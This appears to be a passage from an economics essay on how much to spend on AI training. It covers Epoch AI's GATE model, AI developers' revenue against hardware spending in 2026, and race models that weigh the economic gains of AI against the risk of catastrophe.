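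His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that a much larger artificial mind might be only slightly better than a human one, for example at predicting chaotic events. Shulman answered that his argument doesn't depend on AI being smarter than people. He said Japan has a much bigger economy than Singapore because it has many more people, and making many copies of an AI that matches the best professionals would enlarge the economy in the same way.

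That is a good reply, but it weakens the argument as a case for training. If most of the gain comes from having more copies, the money should go to chips to run them. Training still matters because a developer pays for it once and can then put the same model on every chip. A training run that makes the model 1% more productive is worth 1% of everything the copies earn, so it makes sense to spend more on training when there are more chips to run the model. With 20 million chips at Shulman's wage, that 1% would be $175 billion a year, nearly 400 times what the Grok 4 run cost.

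Shulman also thinks that AI could speed up its own development. When Patel asked him how in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, he started with a study of computer chips. Over the period studied, the computing power that a dollar buys rose a millionfold, while the number of researchers needed to keep up the progress rose 18-fold. Those increases are about 20 doublings and about four doublings, so computing power per dollar doubled almost five times for each doubling of the research workforce.

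If AI does the research, each doubling of computing power also doubles the number of AI researchers. That is far more than the next doubling requires, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. Better software speeds this up further, because developers can use it at once on every chip they already own. This could start before AI fully replaces human researchers. Shulman suggests watching for the point where AI makes them 50% to 100% more productive.

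If Shulman is right, training a better model today also makes later AI cheaper and brings it sooner, so the simple calculation above undervalues that training. He acknowledges that anything the research needs but AI can't supply will eventually hold it back. Later in the same interview, he and Patel discuss the chances of AI systems taking over, so his estimate of what AI is worth shouldn't be read as advice to build it as fast as possible.

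### How the GATE model works

How much to spend also depends on what it costs to speed AI up. Epoch AI built a computer model of the world economy to weigh this cost against the benefits. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, sets out the equations. In the model, a planner controls the whole economy and each year divides the world's output among consumption, AI hardware, research on better chips, research on better software, and ordinary capital such as buildings. The planner also divides the available computing between training and inference.

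**Buying chips.** Expanding quickly costs more per chip, because factories take years to build. Let *x* be the number of chips bought in a year as a fraction of those already installed. As a multiple of the normal price of the whole existing stock, the cost is

[(1 + *ax*)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ*a*)

By default, *a* is 2 and χ is 4. Adding 25% to the stock in a year then costs about twice the normal price per chip, and adding 100% costs ten times as much as normal. About 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

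**Research.** If *H* is the computing power that a dollar buys and *R* is spending on chip research, then

yearly growth of *H* = θ × *H*^(−φ) × *R*^λ

Here θ sets the overall pace, and φ makes progress harder as chips improve. The default for λ is 0.14, so doubling the research budget speeds progress by only 10%. Software progress follows an equation of the same form. Effective compute is the capacity of the chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so doubling software efficiency counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

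**Automation.** The effective compute that has gone into the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. Above a certain threshold, each tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do everything:

share automated = *f* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *g* ÷ Δ)

In this equation, *f* is the share already automated at the start, Δ is the number of tenfold increases between the threshold and full automation, and *g* is the number still to go. If Δ were 5, each tenfold increase would automate a fifth of the tasks that people do at the start. Inference can replace some training. Up to a limit, using 10 to 100 times as much computing to run a model improves its abilities about as much as training it with 10 times as much.

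**Production.** Computing that the planner doesn't use for training runs "digital workers" on the automated tasks. The economy's total labour input is

[average over all tasks of (workers on the task)^ρ]^(1 ÷ ρ)

where the workers can be human or digital. The parameter ρ controls how badly a shortage of labour on one task holds back the rest. GATE's default is −0.65 and users can choose anything from −5 to −0.2, with lower values meaning tighter bottlenecks. Economists call the resulting drag on growth a Baumol effect. The table shows what happens if AI supplies unlimited labour for a third of all tasks and people do the rest.

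| ρ | Increase in labour input if displaced workers leave the workforce | If they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 7.6 times | 11.4 times |
| −0.65 (default) | 1.9 times | 2.8 times |
| −5 | 1.08 times | 1.6 times |

Output then depends on labour input and capital, with exponents of 0.65 and 0.35. Higher output leaves more to invest in chips and research, and the cycle repeats.

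**The planner's goal.** The planner picks a path for all this spending that maximises the sum, over every future year *t*, of

e^(−(δ − *n*)*t*) × (*c*^(1 − η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η)

Here *c* is consumption per person, the discount rate δ is 5%, population growth *n* is 0.25%, and η is 1.45, so extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot. This objective and the limit on total output determine the level of investment. The planner cuts today's consumption until the last dollar spent on chips or research does as much good later, after discounting, as a dollar of consumption does now.

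### GATE's results

Potlogea and Ho report that, with the default settings of Epoch AI's model *GATE* (2025), the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of gross world product. When Epoch AI announced the model three months earlier, it gave a figure of 20%, or nearly $20 trillion, and called it unrealistic. By comparison, the model assumes that actual spending on AI hardware starts at roughly $200 billion a year, and even the 2026 rate of $1 trillion is only a twenty-fifth of the level Potlogea and Ho report. The model's planner invests this much long before AI earns it back because full automation is worth so much that even a small delay is costly.

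The $25 trillion covers all investment in AI, including chip factories, data centres, the chips that serve customers, and research on hardware and software. Potlogea and Ho don't give a separate figure for training, so their result supports more computing in total but doesn't show that training should get a larger share of it. If a planner bought several times as many chips and kept the same split between training and other uses, the amount of training would still grow several times over.

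Potlogea and Ho then added two factors that might reduce investment. The first was an "R&D wedge", which represents spillovers by making the planner undervalue research. Setting the wedge at 10 barely changed investment in 2025. The second was uncertainty about automation, with a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it could automate all of them. With both factors included, the best level of investment fell to about 15% of gross world product, which is still around $16 trillion.

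Growth in the model accelerates sharply well before AI can do every task. With the default settings, it can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI can do between 50% and 70% of them. When Potlogea and Ho added the wedge and the uncertainty and stopped displaced workers from changing tasks, growth still reached 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated. They had expected bottlenecks to slow growth much more.

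### How far to trust the results

In the default version of GATE, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, compared with about 3% a year in recent history. Potlogea and Ho call this "far too aggressive to be plausible". This also weakens their $25 trillion investment figure, because the planner invests that much in expectation of that growth. If the growth comes later, the investment is worth less today, and a planner who knew this would invest less.

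Potlogea and Ho also can't fully explain why real investment is so much lower. Investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, they may be unsure what it would cost to automate physical work, or they may be following the crowd. They may also have seen something the model leaves out. Potlogea and Ho conclude that current investment is probably too low but treat the simulations as only modest evidence for this, which seems about right.

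Part of the gap may come from how GATE prices chips. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, so buyers added about two chips for every one already sold. In GATE's cost formula, expanding that fast costs 39 times the normal price. Roughly 13 million H100-equivalents at $30,000 each would normally cost $400 billion, but about $16 trillion under that formula. Companies actually spent hundreds of billions. Even if the planner spent the whole $25 trillion on chips, it would buy only about 2.3 new chips for each existing one, not much more than the world bought in 2025.

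Much of the $25 trillion is therefore a premium for speed, and real buyers didn't have to pay a premium nearly that large. The world may still have invested too little in 2025, since a planner facing lower prices would have bought more. But the gap between the model's investment and actual investment is far smaller when measured in chips than in dollars.

Potlogea and Ho's test of spillovers is weaker than it looks. They write that a wedge of 10 means the planner counts each dollar of research as ten cents. Because λ is only 0.14, this cuts the perceived value of an extra research dollar by just 28% (10^−0.14 ≈ 0.72), whereas a company that captured a tenth of the benefits of its research would see that value fall by 90%. They also write that the planner underestimates the returns by the full factor of 10, which would be a much stronger test, so it isn't clear which version they ran. In both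 versions, the planner still expects the whole benefit of every chip. Spillovers could therefore explain more of the gap than Potlogea and Ho think, which would strengthen the case that private companies invest too little.

The added uncertainty is also mild. Even in the planner's bad scenario, AI can do 30% of all tasks, which is enough for very fast growth in the default simulations. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years, and a planner who took that possibility seriously would invest less.

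Critics of GATE have pointed out other omissions. Companies take time to adopt new technology, manual work needs robots as well as software, and firms with market power might restrict the supply of AI to keep prices high. All of these would delay or shrink the benefits. GATE also leaves out the supply of training data, and it assumes that enough computing will eventually automate every task.

Potlogea and Ho reply that some AI researchers consider the model too cautious. It doesn't allow for the feedback loop Shulman describes, in which AI improves its own software so fast that its abilities leap ahead without more chips or faster economic growth. It also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would raise growth further. Potlogea and Ho take the criticism from both sides as a reason to avoid extreme confidence in either direction.

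That is a fair point about growth over several decades, but these omissions don't cancel out for investment in 2025. Slow adoption and a shortage of robots would mostly reduce the early benefits, which count most when the planner discounts the future by 5% a year. Progress outside AI builds up gradually and matters more later. A sudden leap in software would come early enough to make up for the delays, so the right level of investment in 2025 depends a good deal on how likely that leap is.

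GATE also leaves out the possibility that AI does serious harm, which is a more serious omission if the aim is to decide how much training is worth doing. The planner maximises the consumption of a typical household, and more capable AI never threatens that household's future. Users can cap the size of training runs to see the effect of regulation, but the cap can only make people worse off because the model contains no harm for it to prevent. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge in a brief aside that the benefits of more investment have to be weighed against the harms of AI development.

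If hurrying added a little over 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that ended the world economy, the expected economic loss would cancel the gain from getting automation a year sooner. That gain is worth $50 trillion, while future world output is worth about $2,200 trillion, assuming it stays at $110 trillion a year and is discounted at 5%. These figures don't count the lives lost in such a catastrophe.

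## The view that paying customers should set the amount

In practice, companies and their investors, not a planner, decide how much money goes into AI, and they can use a much simpler test than GATE's. They should buy the chips and train the model if customers will eventually pay enough to cover the cost, plus something extra for the risk that they won't. On this view, the right amount of training is whatever passes that test, and nobody has to guess when AI will automate the economy.

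Customers usually know better than a forecaster what a model is worth in their own work. Investors who guess wrong lose their own money, so they have a reason to be careful. A developer that can't earn back the cost of its last model will also struggle to raise money for a bigger one, so mistakes tend to get corrected.

The difficulty with this view is that today's revenue comes from models that developers have already trained, often with less computing than they use now, while customers of future models will have to repay what developers spend on training today.

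### What $1 trillion of hardware has to earn

Suppose companies spend $1 trillion on data centres, roughly what the world was spending on AI each year by 2026. Assume $600 billion goes on chips and servers and $400 billion on buildings and power equipment. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, the economists Wachter and Wachter (2026) give chips and servers a life of four years and assume that investors want a 15% annual return. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that the buildings last 15 to 20 years (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*).

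If something costs *C* and lasts *n* years, and investors want a return of *r*, it has to earn this much each year:

*C* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

By the formula used for mortgage payments, the chips have to earn $210 billion a year and the buildings $68 billion a year for 15 years. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. At that price, $1 trillion buys 26 gigawatts of capacity, and running it costs another $24 billion a year, which brings the total to $302 billion a year.

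That covers only the computing, and developers also have to pay for staff, sales and everything else. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives figures from the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.3 billion, spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, and made an operating loss of $693 million. Its other costs were therefore about $8 billion, or half its revenue. If half of each dollar is left to pay for computing, developers need about $600 billion of revenue a year to pay for $1 trillion of hardware.

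| Return investors want | Life of chips | Yearly cost of computing | Revenue needed if 50% is left for computing | If 70% is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 years | $214 billion | $428 billion | $306 billion |
| 10% | 4 years | $266 billion | $531 billion | $379 billion |
| 15% | 6 years | $251 billion | $501 billion | $358 billion |
| 15% | 4 years | $302 billion | $604 billion | $432 billion |
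| 15% | 3 years | $355 billion | $710 billion | $507 billion |
| 25% | 4 years | $381 billion | $763 billion | $545 billion |

These figures apply to chips that are in use from the day companies pay for them. If the chips sit idle for the first year, the revenue needed later rises by almost 15% at the middle rate of return.

They also cover only one year's purchases. If companies spend $1 trillion every year, by the fourth year they need about $2.4 trillion of revenue a year, or 2% of gross world product. That is about a twentieth of what the world's workers earn, so companies could reach it if AI took over a modest share of that work, but it is far more than customers pay for AI now.

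### What companies spend and what developers earn

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Some of this pays for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, but most of the recent growth comes from AI. Wachter and Wachter expect these four companies and Oracle to spend $1.09 trillion in 2027. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reported that Bank of America's estimate for the big data-centre companies is up to $1.16 trillion.

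The two developers that sell the most AI earn much less than that.

| July to September 2026 | Revenue | Operating loss | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17 billion | $0.6 billion | The company's own figures (quarterly accounts are normally unaudited) |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | Anonymous sources |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the OpenAI revenue figure to a person who spoke to Bloomberg, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) attributes the loss to a source quoted by The Information. The revenue gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is partly due to accounting. According to the Russian-language article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts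 only its share of some of those sales.

There are conflicting reports about OpenAI's more recent sales. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that unnamed sources put its annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. But OpenAI reportedly told investors that month that it was earning about $50 billion a year. *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November and that the company was running nearly 20% below its own projections for the quarter. The $70 billion figure was probably too high.

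Together, the two developers took in $27 billion in a quarter when the four big companies spent $210 billion. The shortfall is smaller than this one-to-eight ratio suggests, because the equipment will earn money for years and OpenAI and Anthropic will use only part of it. Patel estimates that they are taking about 30% of the computing capacity added in 2026. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also earn money from AI through their cloud businesses, but some of that comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, so adding all of it to the $27 billion would count some dollars twice.

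A fairer comparison is between OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue and the computing they use themselves. Patel says each had about 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and would have more than 5 by the end of the year. On the assumptions above, a gigawatt requires about $23 billion of revenue a year, so 10 gigawatts require $230 billion. At their third-quarter pace, the two companies together bring in $108 billion a year, so they would have to more than double their revenue to pay for that computing.

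### Revenue per megawatt

Patel makes the same comparison for one megawatt, a thousandth of a gigawatt. He says a developer pays $10 million to $15 million a year for a megawatt of computing, a range that includes the $11.5 million calculated above. He says customers paid OpenAI less than the computing cost when it served GPT-4 on older Nvidia chips. By August 2026, Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt.

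That figure seems to cover only the computing that serves customers. Patel thinks developers have used about 40% of their computing to serve customers and 60% for research and training, which would bring the average down to $20 million per megawatt Anthropic uses. The reported figures support this. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to $68 billion a year, and if it was using about 3.5 gigawatts by then, it earned $19 million per megawatt. OpenAI, with about the same power, earned only $11 million per megawatt, which would barely pay for the computing and helps explain its large losses.

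There are still reasons to be cautious about Patel's numbers. SemiAnalysis sells its research to the chip and AI industries, so it does better when they are booming. His figures in the interview also range from $30 million to more than $60 million per megawatt, and it isn't always clear what he is dividing by.

His figures can be used to work out how much training customers pay for. Let *p* be the revenue from each megawatt that serves customers, *c* the cost of a megawatt, and *m* the fraction of revenue left after costs other than computing. Revenue covers the whole computing bill only if

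share of computing used for research and training ≤ 1 − *c* ÷ (*p* × *m*)

If a megawatt of computing costs $12.5 million and half of revenue is left to spend on computing, a developer that earns $50 million from each megawatt serving customers can use half of its computing for research and training. One that earns $30 million can use only a sixth, and one that earns $100 million can use three quarters. Anthropic came close to breaking even in the third quarter, so its customers were paying for nearly all of its training, while investors were paying for much of OpenAI's.

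A developer may be able to afford more training without having a good reason to do it. The last megawatt it uses for training should add more to future profits than it would earn serving customers today, and the developer can't tell whether it does from average revenue per megawatt. Investors may also be right to fund training that revenue from current customers can't cover, if the next model will sell much better.

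### Working backwards from investment

Wachter and Wachter use companies' spending to infer what those companies must expect AI to earn, rather than predicting the earnings themselves. In their model, the amount of equipment a company wants rises in proportion to its productivity, meaning how much it can produce with a given amount of equipment. A company that suddenly buys many more chips must therefore believe that AI has become much more productive.

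They start with the $155 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle invested in 2022, before the boom. If that only replaced the quarter of their equipment that wore out each year, the companies owned $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027, they are on course to spend $2,452 billion. Suppose productivity rises by a factor of *x*, so that they want *x* times as much equipment. In the first year, they replace what has worn out and buy all the extra equipment, and in each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the new total:

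2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (*x* − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × *x*]

This gives *x* ≈ 2.7. If productivity rises by less than that, the investment earns less than the 15% a year that investors want.

The factor of 2.7 applies only to the AI sector, which produced about 3% of American output before the boom, so it would raise GDP by about 5% by 2030. In other scenarios that Wachter and Wachter describe, further breakthroughs raise GDP by 20% or 58%. Those scenarios depend on a 50% chance of another breakthrough in each of two years. The researchers chose that figure to represent maximum uncertainty and did not estimate it from data.

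Even the 2.7 depends on a guess about spending in 2027, which accounts for 44% of the total. No company had given formal guidance for that year when the paper came out. If spending in 2027 only matches 2026, the factor falls to 2.4. The return investors want doesn't affect the factor, because in the model that return changes the desired amount of equipment by the same proportion before and after the boom.

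The method can't show whether the companies are right, because it assumes that they invest sensibly and works out what they must believe. If applied to the telecom companies that laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, it would also have implied a huge rise in productivity. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this and add that each company might be building for a market that only one of them can win. They redid the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor, and the factor ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. The estimates could also be too low, since cautious managers or companies trying to keep prices high would invest too little.

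Their equations can also show how much a mistake would cost. If companies have bought enough equipment for productivity to rise 2.7-fold and it actually rises by a factor of *x*, the yearly return on the last dollar invested is

0.40 × (*x* ÷ 2.7)^(2/3) − 0.25

If productivity only doubles, the return falls from 15% to 8%. If it rises by half, the return is 2%, and if it doesn't rise at all, investors lose 4% a year. Actual losses could be much larger, because the model doesn't account for a glut of computing pushing down the price of AI.

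### Is it a bubble?

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. In the United States, 0.7% of output is about $220 billion a year, well below the $600 billion of revenue needed to repay a single year's $1 trillion of investment.

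But the two numbers measure different things. If a company replaces $100 of labour with $80 of AI, the developer earns $80 but the economy saves only $20. Developers could therefore earn a lot while AI raises productivity very little. Acemoglu's estimate is still bad news for investors, because if AI saves customers so little, developers can't raise prices much before customers go back to human labour.

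In *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, written for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Martens (2024) worries more about rising costs. The cost of training a leading model grew about 2.5-fold a year from 2016 to 2023. At that rate, a single model would cost $60 billion in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035, and the data centres would cost several times more. Meanwhile, companies that adopt a new technology usually have to retrain staff and reorganise, so their productivity can fall before it rises.

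Martens calculates that productivity in the advanced economies would have to grow by 3% a year to support these costs to 2030. He compares this with Acemoglu's estimate, which he gives as 0.5%, and Goldman Sachs's, which is nearly 10%. His summary describes both as yearly rates, but in the paper itself they are totals for a decade. This strengthens his case, because even the Goldman Sachs estimate comes to only about 1% a year.

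But developers don't have to follow the trend. If a $10 billion model doesn't earn its money back, they can decide not to build a $60 billion one. Martens shows that costs can't keep growing at this rate for long without a big rise in productivity, but not that developers are already spending too much. He also points out that developers can recover the cost of a large model more easily by spreading it over many smaller models based on the large one.

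Revenue has grown much faster than sceptics expected. Anthropic's was 14 times higher in the first half of 2026 than a year before. In the second quarter, its revenue rose by 1,368% while its computing and infrastructure costs rose by 300%, and it made its first operating profit. Nearly 12,000 organisations were spending at least $100,000 a year with the company, up from fewer than 1,000. Of its $80.7 billion net loss for the half-year, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

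Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* uses this kind of growth to answer the sceptics. On current trends, the computers that train a leading model in 2030 would cost over $100 billion, and developers' revenue would justify that if it kept growing at its recent rate. Google DeepMind commissioned the report, and much of the dispute is about whether revenue will keep growing, which the report assumes. But the claim that revenue will be large enough already looks fairly safe. By the calculation above, $100 billion of hardware requires about $60 billion of revenue a year, and Anthropic was earning at a higher rate than that by the third quarter of 2026.

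It is much less clear that customers will repay $1 trillion of spending every year. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. Growth of 47% a quarter would still increase revenue almost fivefold in a year, but OpenAI's revenue barely grew between September and November. Two slow months are weak evidence, but they matter more when companies have already ordered the chips. Anthropic alone has nearly $900 billion of computing commitments, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), or 13 times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate.

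Investors can't agree either. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $45 billion more than they took in during the third quarter, and that the big technology companies' combined market value fell by almost $900 billion after they reported their results. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost the most. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports that its investors feared it was spending too much, but also that it might fall behind by spending too little. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion on the stock market, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and investors valued it at about $2 trillion.

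Nvidia, TSMC and other suppliers put another $26 billion into Anthropic. Their investment is weaker evidence of Anthropic's prospects than an outsider's would be, because some of the money will come back to them as orders for chips.

So many customers now pay for AI that a complete collapse looks unlikely. But as of December 2026, investors could still lose a lot of money if demand grows more slowly than they planned for, even if AI turns out to be very useful.

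### What customers' payments leave out

Investors who predicted every future payment correctly would still fund the wrong amount of training, because revenue measures only the value the developer can collect.

Patel thinks users keep most of the value of AI, and gives the examples of Jane Street, a financial trading firm that uses AI to make money, and Meta, which uses it to improve its advertising and keep people on its apps longer. These examples aren't ideal, because some of a trading firm's profits are other traders' losses, and an extra half hour on Instagram may be worth more to Meta than to the person scrolling. But a programmer who saves a day's work with a $20 subscription clearly gets more out of the model than the company that developed it does.

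The price customers pay is a fairly good guide to how many chips should serve them, because a customer who buys one more hour of computing pays roughly what that hour is worth to them. It is a worse guide to how much computing should go to training, because a better model helps every customer at once and they don't all value it equally. Suppose an improvement is worth $50 to one customer and $500 to another, and the developer has to charge both the same price. If it charges $50, it collects $100. If it charges $500, it loses the first customer and collects $500. Training that costs $520 would be worth doing, because the improvement is worth $550 in total, but no single price would cover the cost.

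Harms to other people have the opposite effect. A customer who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers pays the same price as one who uses it to protect them, and the hospital's losses don't appear in the developer's accounts. Investors' mistakes can also hurt other people. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, so lenders carry some of the risk, and heavy borrowing can raise interest rates for everyone else. Shareholders can't lose more than they put in, so even careful ones have little financial reason to worry about a disaster that would cost the world many times what the company is worth.

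## The view that society should hold training below what developers would choose

Developers might pay for too much training for two reasons. They compete to be first, so part of what one gains comes at the others' expense, and faster training may make a catastrophe more likely. The two arguments often appear together, but neither depends on the other. Racing could waste money even if the product were harmless, and dangerous training would be a problem even if only one company did it.

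### Spending to be first

Suppose two developers compete for a market that will bring the winner $100 billion in profit, before the cost of training. Each can spend either $10 billion or $30 billion on training, and its chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. The table shows one developer's expected profit.

| | Rival spends $10 billion | Rival spends $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
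| Developer spends $10 billion | $40 billion | $15 billion |
| Developer spends $30 billion | $45 billion | $20 billion |

Whatever its rival does, each developer expects to make $5 billion more by spending $30 billion than by spending $10 billion. Both therefore spend $30 billion, and each expects to make $20 billion, when it could have expected $40 billion if both had spent $10 billion. The extra $40 billion they spend on training between them doesn't change either developer's chances.

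If developers can spend any amount to compete for a $100 billion prize, two of them will spend $25 billion each, for a total of half the prize. Five will spend $16 billion each, for a total of 80% of the prize.

Whether society loses from the race depends on what the extra training produces. The race was worth its cost if customers gain $60 billion from better models, beyond what the developers collect, but it wasted $30 billion if they gain only $10 billion. A race may also partly make up for research spillovers, which lead developers to train less than would be best for society.

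Economists have studied this problem since the late 1970s in models of patent races. A company that finishes an invention one month before its rival gets the whole patent, but the public gets the invention only one month sooner. The company's reward for hurrying can therefore be much larger than the benefit to everyone else. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reviews this literature, including later models in which companies watch each other's progress and get discouraged when they fall behind.

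Competition in AI is milder than a patent race, because nobody gets a legal monopoly and customers can switch to a better model next year. OpenAI and Anthropic both earn billions of dollars a quarter. Still, each has a strong reason to fear falling behind, and part of what each spends to keep up only cancels out the other's spending.

### Racing when a disaster would hit everyone

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

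Fudenberg and Koh ask why it is so hard for developers to hold back. In their model, two companies improve their technology at a steady pace until they stop for good. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Developing the technology further risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits, while using what they already have is safe.

Each company compares the percentage gain in profits from a little more progress with the chance that the progress causes a disaster. If another month would raise its profits by 3% and the risk is 1%, it continues. The two companies stop when the risk equals the percentage gain.

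If each company can see at once when the other stops, neither goes past that point. A company can safely stop first because its rival will notice and stop too. If the rival is slow to notice, the company that stops first falls behind in the meantime. When monitoring is bad enough, both may keep going until there is a disaster. The same can happen when each company thinks its rival might be reckless enough never to stop. Better monitoring usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can make things worse, because each company then prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop.

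In this model, a disaster harms only the companies, which lose their profits. Since a real catastrophe would hurt billions of people, even the natural stopping point is later than society would want. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about two developers racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Each considers only its own loss from a catastrophe, though the total loss is at least twice as large, so both deploy too early. One remedy is for the developers to promise that the winner will share its profits, which makes winning less important.

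### What a common speed limit might achieve

The economist Li Gan (2026) quantifies the race between AI developers in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. He models three developers that divide their computing among research on more capable AI, safety research and serving customers. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

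Gan assumes that developers racing at full speed put half of their computing into capability research, take 18 months to finish and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

A developer in this model accepts one more month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard (the monthly risks added together) by at least

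*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

Here *N* is the number of developers and *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. The developer multiplies *r* by *N* because it bears only one *N*th of the danger it creates. The second term is the effect of competing for the prize. κ, set at 0.075, measures how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to earn, set at a half:

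3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

If one rule slowed all three developers equally, none would fall behind the others. Another month's delay would then be in their joint interest even if it reduced the hazard by only 0.25%.

| | Share of computing used for capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One developer nearly stops | 0.06% for that one, 35% for the others | not given | 57% |
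| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If the five developers discussed earlier had all followed the 7.7% rule at the end of 2025, their capability research would have used about 3% of the world's operating AI chips. Their research and training actually used roughly one fifth.

These figures depend too heavily on the model's assumptions to set a real limit. Gan chose κ to make the model's developers put half of their computing into research, so the model can't show that competition causes real developers to do the same. The model's developers also earn nothing from customers until the race ends, which gives them an unrealistically strong reason to favor research. The share of computing they put into research rises from 11% with two developers to 95% with four.

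The results also depend heavily on the starting risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the best common rule lowers it to 3.8%. If the starting risk is below about 12%, no value of κ makes the developers choose to put half of their computing into research. AI researchers' median estimates of the risk in surveys are 5% to 10%, although those aren't estimates for a race this fast.

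The most important assumption is that safety improves with time. Under this assumption, each month of safety work removes about 8% of the remaining danger, and half of that progress needs no dedicated computing. If researchers learned nothing in the extra months, slowing down would make things worse, because people would be exposed to dangerous systems for longer. The case for slower training therefore depends on how well the extra time would be used.

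### How much risk faster growth is worth

Gan asks what would be best for the developers. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much danger people in general should accept in return for getting richer. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* of 10% a year, but each year of use has a probability δ of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it.

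A person who consumes *c* gets this much utility, the economist's measure of wellbeing:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

The curvature, γ, controls how quickly extra consumption stops mattering. Being dead counts as zero, and the constant *ū* makes life worth living. When γ is 1, the utility formula becomes *ū* + log *c*. If γ is above 1, utility can never exceed *ū*, however rich people become.

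As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to them and another gain in consumption becomes less so. Society should run the AI until

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = *g* ÷ δ

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average consumption. If δ is 1%, then *g* ÷ δ is 10, so society should continue until a year of life is worth ten times consumption.

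Take the case where γ is 2. If today's consumption equals 1, the ratio on the left is *ū* × *c* − 1. It has to equal 6 today, so *ū* is 7. The stopping point is therefore

7*c* − 1 = 10, so *c* = 11 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.57

At 10% growth, consumption takes about 4.5 years to rise by 57%. Over that time, the chance of extinction adds up to about 4%.

| γ | Consumption rises to | Years of running AI | Total chance of extinction |
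|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

With γ at 1, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. But if δ is 2%, *g* ÷ δ is 5, which is already below today's ratio of 6, so society should shut the AI down immediately in all three cases. Jones says that he made up both values of δ, and nobody knows the true value well enough to say which is closer.

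### When AI also helps people live longer

In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a single gamble. Society either does without AI, in which case consumption grows by 2% a year, or accepts a one-off chance of extinction in return for 10% growth. With γ at 2, the value of the future is

7 ÷ (0.01 + *m*) − 1 ÷ (0.01 + *m* + *g*)

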